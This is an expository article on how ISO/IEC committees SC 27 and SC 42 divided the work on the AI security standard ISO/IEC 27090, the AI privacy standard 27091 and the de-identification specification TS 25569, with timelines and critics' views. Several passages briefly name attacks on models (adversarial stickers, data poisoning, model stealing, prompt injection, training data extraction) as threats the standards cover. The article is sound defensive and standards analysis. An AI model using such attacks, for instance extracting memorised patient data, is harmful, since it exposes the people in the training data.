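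SC 27's WG 4 treats the stickers as an evasion attack. An attacker who can query the classifier thousands of times can try out stickers until one works, so the maker might limit queries or watch for long runs of nearly identical images. Neither measure helps against snow, and a sign hidden by snow is outside the scope of ISO/IEC 27090. A robustness proof is of limited practical use against an attacker, since a vandal can make changes larger than ε. A carmaker needs both security and robustness work, and some measures, such as training the classifier on altered signs, belong to both.

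The boundary between the subcommittees is less clear in the documents. ISO/IEC TR 24028, SC 42's 2020 overview of trustworthiness, covers threats to AI systems and ways of mitigating them. NorwAI, a Norwegian AI research centre, lists security and privacy among the properties the report discusses. The report briefly describes data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model stealing, so SC 42 had covered several of these threats in print two years before WG 4's proposal.

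SC 42 did not develop that account into a security standard of its own. The closest thing to a public explanation is in the October 2024 *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, where Filip (2024), the group's convenor, wrote that on security and privacy WG 3 was "following AHG 3, PWIs and NPs in SC 27". He did not say what AHG 3 was, and the group that SC 42 had earlier set up for SC 27 was AHG 4. The rest of the line shows that WG 3 was tracking SC 27's projects instead of starting its own. Filip did, however, list the robustness of AI in general, beyond neural networks, among the subjects WG 3 still had to cover.

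SC 42's chair, Diab, similarly named security in slides from 2024 as an area where other JTC 1 committees write standards for use across many fields. Both statements date from two years after WG 4's project began, so they show that SC 42 accepted the arrangement but not how it came about.

Testing may cause more overlap than guidance has. SC 27, whose WG 3 writes the criteria for evaluating the security of IT products, registered a preliminary item on evaluating AI-based technology in April 2024. Two years later, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) asked for a first working draft on extending those criteria, the ISO/IEC 15408 series, to AI functions. It was also collecting attack scenarios against deep learning for another project, ISO/IEC 25959. A laboratory evaluating the road sign classifier under such criteria would probably run many of the same tests as one measuring its robustness.

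### The European arrangement

Europe gave AI cybersecurity to its AI committee, JTC 21. According to the scope on BSI's website, the proposed European standard covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate, which goes further than ISO/IEC 27090's guidance. Europe probably chose JTC 21 because the EU's AI Act deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single article. The two efforts have shared some material. In slides from February 2024, van der Veer reported that the OWASP AI Exchange, an open collection of AI security advice, had a liaison with the ISO/IEC 27090 project, and that JTC 21 had adopted the Exchange's content word for word.

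### Was four years too long?

When the text was in its final draft stage, ISO27001security's blog post *AI security standard 27090* complained that SC 27 had started work in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, yet would still publish a standard mainly about deliberate attacks. The post said the standard pays too little attention to accidents, design flaws, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation. It also regretted that the standard leaves out the use of AI for defence.

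The criticism of the pace is fair. The standard was published about four years and five months after the first vote probably ended, and 17 months after its target date. Writing the committee draft and voting on it took the first 22 months, and comments, further votes and editing took the other 31. Of SC 42's own two standards, one had taken four years and the other a little over three.

The complaint about scope is weaker. Design flaws and harm to the public are real risks, but SC 42's risk and management standards already cover them, so a security standard that also covered them would have repeated that work. The objection about insider threats is better, because an employee with access to the training data is well placed to poison it.

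The same blogger also argued for patience, because AI risks and controls change daily, which makes agreement hard, and because a published standard gives later editions something to improve on. The drafters used some of the time to keep up with these changes. The published standard includes "prompt injection", a term that became common only in the autumn of 2022, after the vote on the proposal. SC 42 might not have been quicker. Filip reported in October 2024 that the third part of the robustness series had moved to a 36-month track, and that its editors had cancelled two meetings because nobody had sent contributions.

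The delay probably did limited harm to companies that wanted advice, since the OWASP material was free to use in the meantime. It matters more for certification, because the changes to ISO/IEC 27002 and ISO/IEC 42001 that the Dutch notice mentioned would each need a separate project on a development track of at least 18 months.

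## AI privacy: ISO/IEC 27091 in SC 27, 2019 to 2026

SC 27's AI privacy standard grew out of a study that its privacy working group, WG 5, opened in October 2018. The fullest public account of the study is *Completed study periods and pwis*, a log on the wiki of the Internet Privacy Engineering Network (IPEN).

### The study of AI and privacy

Seven experts led the study, including Antonio Kung of France, Srinivas Poosarla of India, and Peter Deussen of Germany, the editor of SC 42's AI risk standard. SC 27 planned to spend twelve months on the study and expected to collaborate closely with SC 42.

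The study's leaders gave a first report in Tel Aviv in April 2019. That month, SC 42 gave its WG 3 until 15 June to send comments on the study through the liaison representative, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The leaders gave their second report in Paris in October. No comments from WG 3 are public, so it is unclear whether WG 3 sent any or whether they changed anything.

In October 2019, SC 42 put Deussen in charge of AHG 4, its group for collaborating with SC 27, while the study he helped to lead was still running. He may therefore have been on both sides of this exchange at once, but IPEN does not give dates for each leader's involvement in the study.

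SC 27 extended the study twice, by six months each time. The first extension covered SC 42's collection of AI use cases and the effect of AI on ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy management standard. The second added security. When the study ended in September 2020, WG 5 continued it as preliminary work item 6089, on the impact of AI on security and privacy. That item had three parts:

| Part of the preliminary item | What became of it |
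|---|---|
| Security and privacy in AI use cases | ISO/IEC TR 27563, a technical report |
| Guidance on privacy in AI systems | ISO/IEC 27091 |
| Guidance on security threats and failures | Moved to preliminary item 7699, which became ISO/IEC 27090 |

The AI security standard that WG 4 developed therefore has some of its roots in WG 5's privacy study.

### SC 42's use cases, assessed by SC 27

SC 42 collected examples of AI in use for its technical report ISO/IEC TR 24030. In April 2019 it asked more than 15 partner organisations for contributions, and the 2021 edition contained over 130 cases. SC 27 used this collection for ISO/IEC TR 27563, published on 25 May 2023. According to its scope, TR 24030 is its main source of cases (ISO/IEC, 2023).

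BSI's *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases* covers an overall assessment of each system, then concerns, risks, controls, assurance and plans. It treats security and privacy separately because the two analyses can differ. For example, a shop that films its customers to count them can store the footage securely and still have no good reason to record their faces.

This is the clearest case of one committee building directly on the other's work, and it did not require a joint working group. However, SC 42 approved a revision of its collection in October 2021, before SC 27 published its report, and the two documents will diverge unless SC 27 updates its own.

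### From ballot to final draft

WG 5 began preparing a formal proposal for the privacy guidance in March 2022, and the ballot opened after its October meeting. DIN's *Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2025), the German project record, dates the start of ISO/IEC 27091 to 3 February 2023. The original publication deadline was exactly three years later, the length of the longest development track.

Progress was slow at first. Comments on the second working draft closed on 25 March 2024, almost 14 months into the project, according to ISO/IEC. In October 2024 SC 27 gave the project nine more months because of "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved", without describing them. The same resolutions name Lenora Zimmerman of the United States as editor, with Byoung Moon Chin of South Korea and Kung as co-editors. Zimmerman and Kung had also led the last phase of the preliminary work.

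The new schedule called for a DIS by 3 November 2025 and publication by 3 November 2026. According to ISO/IEC, voting on the DIS began in early December 2025 and closed on 26 February 2026. Members approved it, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 13 July 2026.

That is the last stage on public record, so as of December 2026 the standard appears to have missed its extended deadline. ISO/IEC 27090 took seven months from the same stage to publication. At that pace, ISO/IEC 27091 would come out in February 2027.

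### Privacy risks over a system's life

ISO/IEC 27091 is guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The Draft International Standard (DIS) is 31 pages long. IsecT, the company behind the ISO27001security website, describes three main clauses on its page *ISO/IEC 27091*. One sets out a framework for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating privacy risks. Another covers attacks on models and ways to limit them, and the third applies privacy engineering to the AI life cycle. An annex provides a template for describing use cases.

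Several of the attacks, including poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, also appear in ISO/IEC 27090. The privacy standard adds training data extraction, in which someone prompts a model until it reproduces text or images it has memorised. It also discusses insiders, a subject the security standard covers weakly, according to the same website.

A hospital that trains a language model to draft discharge letters would meet different risks at different stages:

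| Stage | Privacy risk | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting old letters | They contain details about relatives that the model does not need | Leave those passages out |
| Training | The model memorises a patient with a rare disease | Replace names and other identifying details |
| Use | A member of staff types the start of a letter and gets a real patient's diagnosis | Limit access and filter the output |
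| Retirement | The hospital deletes the letters but keeps a model that has memorised some of them | Delete the model too, or test what it still reveals |

Under the framework, the hospital would judge how likely and how serious each of these is before choosing measures. A small risk of revealing a psychiatric diagnosis may deserve more effort than a larger risk of revealing an appointment date.

### Is the standard too narrow?

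In December 2025 IsecT called the draft's perspective "rather academic and constrained". It listed many omissions, including wider security management, the use of AI for fraud and phishing, the gradual loss of control over personal information, the differences between American and European approaches to privacy, and what happens to valuable models and data when an AI company fails. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025) was milder and described the draft as useful for people who design systems that handle personal data. The reviewer had only skimmed the text, and the final draft may differ.

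WG 5 does not seem to have replied in public. Part of the answer is that the draft, according to IsecT's own page, refers readers to ISO/IEC 27090 for wider security management. Fraud and phishing are also a poor fit for a standard for organisations that want to protect people's data.

The objection about society is stronger, because WG 5 once intended to cover the subject. Its preliminary item described guidance on how AI affects "individual privacy and society at-large", and on how social and regulatory expectations influence where AI is and is not used. By the second working draft, the scope mentioned only privacy risks. The narrower scope probably made the standard easier to finish, and SC 42 already had a technical report on ethical and societal concerns.

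IsecT's best point is about people who withdraw consent after a company has trained a model on their data. The company can't simply look up which parts of the model depend on one person, as it could find and delete a row in a database. Retraining without that person's data works but can be very expensive. Removing personal details before training avoids much of the problem, and SC 42 took up that approach in its own project.

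### De-identifying training data in SC 42

SC 27 already had two standards on de-identification, which means removing or altering the details that identify people in a dataset. ISO/IEC 20889, from 2018, describes and classifies the techniques. ISO/IEC 27559, from 2022, is a framework for managing the risk that someone could still identify the people in the data. *A new standard for anonymization*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes ISO/IEC 27559 as the result of five years' effort.

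The *k*-anonymity measure in ISO/IEC 20889 shows why machine learning makes this difficult. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of indirectly identifying details, such as postcode, birth date and sex, belongs to at least *k* people. With *k* = 5, somebody who knows those three facts about a neighbour has at least five records to choose from. To achieve this, a hospital might replace birth dates with decades and postcodes with regions. But a model trained on the result cannot learn how a disease differs between patients aged 71 and 79. Photographs and free text are even harder to anonymize this way because they have no columns to make coarser.

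Poosarla proposed the SC 42 project at the subcommittee's Seoul meeting in April 2024. In *Report to BIS LITD30 on SC42 meeting held in April 2024*, Poosarla (2024) wrote that he was responding to the privacy risks of data scraped from the web or obtained from unknown sources. Those risks do not explain why he took the project to SC 42.

An early version of the proposal form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Privacy Preservation of training data for ML*, was broader than the project that followed. It proposed a full international standard with requirements on preserving privacy in training data, and stated that companies could not honour people's rights to have their data corrected or deleted. The form has blank boxes where the proposer was meant to confirm having checked for overlap and discussed any with the leaders of existing projects. The form's dates are also blank, so the draft may simply have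 been unfinished.

The version that went to ballot, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)* (2024), asked for a technical specification limited to de-identification. In it, SC 42 said the project would build on ISO/IEC 27091 and both of SC 27's de-identification standards, and denied any overlap with existing work:

| SC 27 standard | SC 42's argument |
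|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20889 | Has no guidance specific to AI and excludes images, audio, video and free text |
| ISO/IEC 27559 | Lists methods but does not explain how to apply them in the AI life cycle |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Covers privacy risks generally and "seems" not to be meant as implementation guidance for training data |

The argument about ISO/IEC 20889 is convincing, since much of the training data for large models is images and free text. The argument about ISO/IEC 27091 is weaker, because that standard was still a working draft at the time and the DIS that followed recommends anonymisation and pseudonymisation, though only in general terms. The two documents will therefore overlap in subject but probably not much in detail.

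WG 5 could have written an AI supplement to ISO/IEC 20889, so none of these arguments shows that SC 42 had to do the work. SC 42's better claim is that the specification also has to preserve the data's value for training, which is a machine learning question. SC 42's WG 2 was already writing a series of data quality standards for that purpose.

### The ballot and SC 27's silence

SC 42 requested the ballot on the de-identification project at its Versailles meeting on 11 October 2024, over the objection of the United States. The resolutions give no reason for the objection, and a wish to protect SC 27's area of work is only one possibility. The project met relatively little resistance compared with others at that meeting. SC 42 requested six ballots on new projects, and the United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four, but the United Kingdom did not object to this one.

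SC 27's resolutions from its plenary on 8 and 9 October do not mention the project. SC 42 had not yet requested the ballot, but the preliminary item was almost six months old. At least one leading member of WG 5 knew about it, because Kung's slides for a May 2024 workshop listed it alongside ISO/IEC 27091 and TR 27563 (Kung, 2024, *OECD Expert Workshop on PETS and AI*). At the same October plenary, SC 27 objected at length to JTC 1's plan for a new privacy subcommittee, so it was willing to defend its privacy work when it saw a threat, but it may not have seen this project as one.

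Voting opened on 4 November 2024 and was due to close on 27 January 2025. Under ISO's rules, a new project needs two thirds of the votes cast and, in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five countries that promise to take part. India sought both. BIS's *Outcome of LITD 30/WG 2 meeting* (2024) records that Poosarla would approach experts for support and the Indian committee's secretary would approach SC 42's voting members. It calls the project "India's proposal", although the form names SC 42 as proposer.

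The vote count is not public, but the proposal must have passed, because the project is now in SC 42's programme as ISO/IEC TS 25569. DIN's *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)* gives the start date as 17 February 2025, three weeks after voting closed. ISO/IEC's entry dates its registration as a new project to 3 February 2026. The unexplained gap of almost a year might reflect a restart or just an updated entry. The specification is at an early stage, and the form's target for publication was January 2028.

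### Experts in both committees

Poosarla knew SC 27's side of the subject well. He had helped lead the original study and was co-editing a WG 5 standard on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. In April 2024, the same month as the Seoul meeting, he took part in WG 5's review of the ISO/IEC 27091 working draft in Manchester, according to his *Report to BIS LITD17 on SC27 meeting held in April 2024* (Poosarla, 2024).

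Others have names that appear in both committees' records:

| Expert | Work in SC 27 | Work in SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas Poosarla, India | Co-led the AI privacy study; co-edits ISO/IEC 27565 on zero-knowledge proofs | Nominated as editor of ISO/IEC TS 25569 |
| Peter Deussen, Germany | Co-led the AI privacy study | Edited ISO/IEC 23894; convened AHG 4 |
| Lenora Zimmerman, United States | Edits ISO/IEC 27091 | Named in 2024 as representative to a society of film and television engineers, subject to final approval |
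| Milan Patel, United Kingdom | Edited ISO/IEC 27090 | Edits an amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 |

Such people can tell one committee what the other is doing long before a draft reaches a vote. It is less clear whether Poosarla did so in April 2024. He wrote separate reports for the two Indian committees that follow SC 27 and SC 42, and neither mentions the other subcommittee. The ballot form describes the ISO/IEC 27091 draft accurately, but SC 42 could have received the draft through the liaison rather than from him.

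National bodies do not always have an expert who works in both subcommittees. In Germany, privacy experts handle ISO/IEC 27091 and data experts handle ISO/IEC TS 25569, so the two groups could send conflicting comments unless somebody compares them. An expert who does work in both subcommittees has no authority to speak for either. SC 27 appointed Rusne Juozapaitiene to represent it to SC 42. She also works on privacy and was co-editing a WG 5 preliminary item with Kung at the time.
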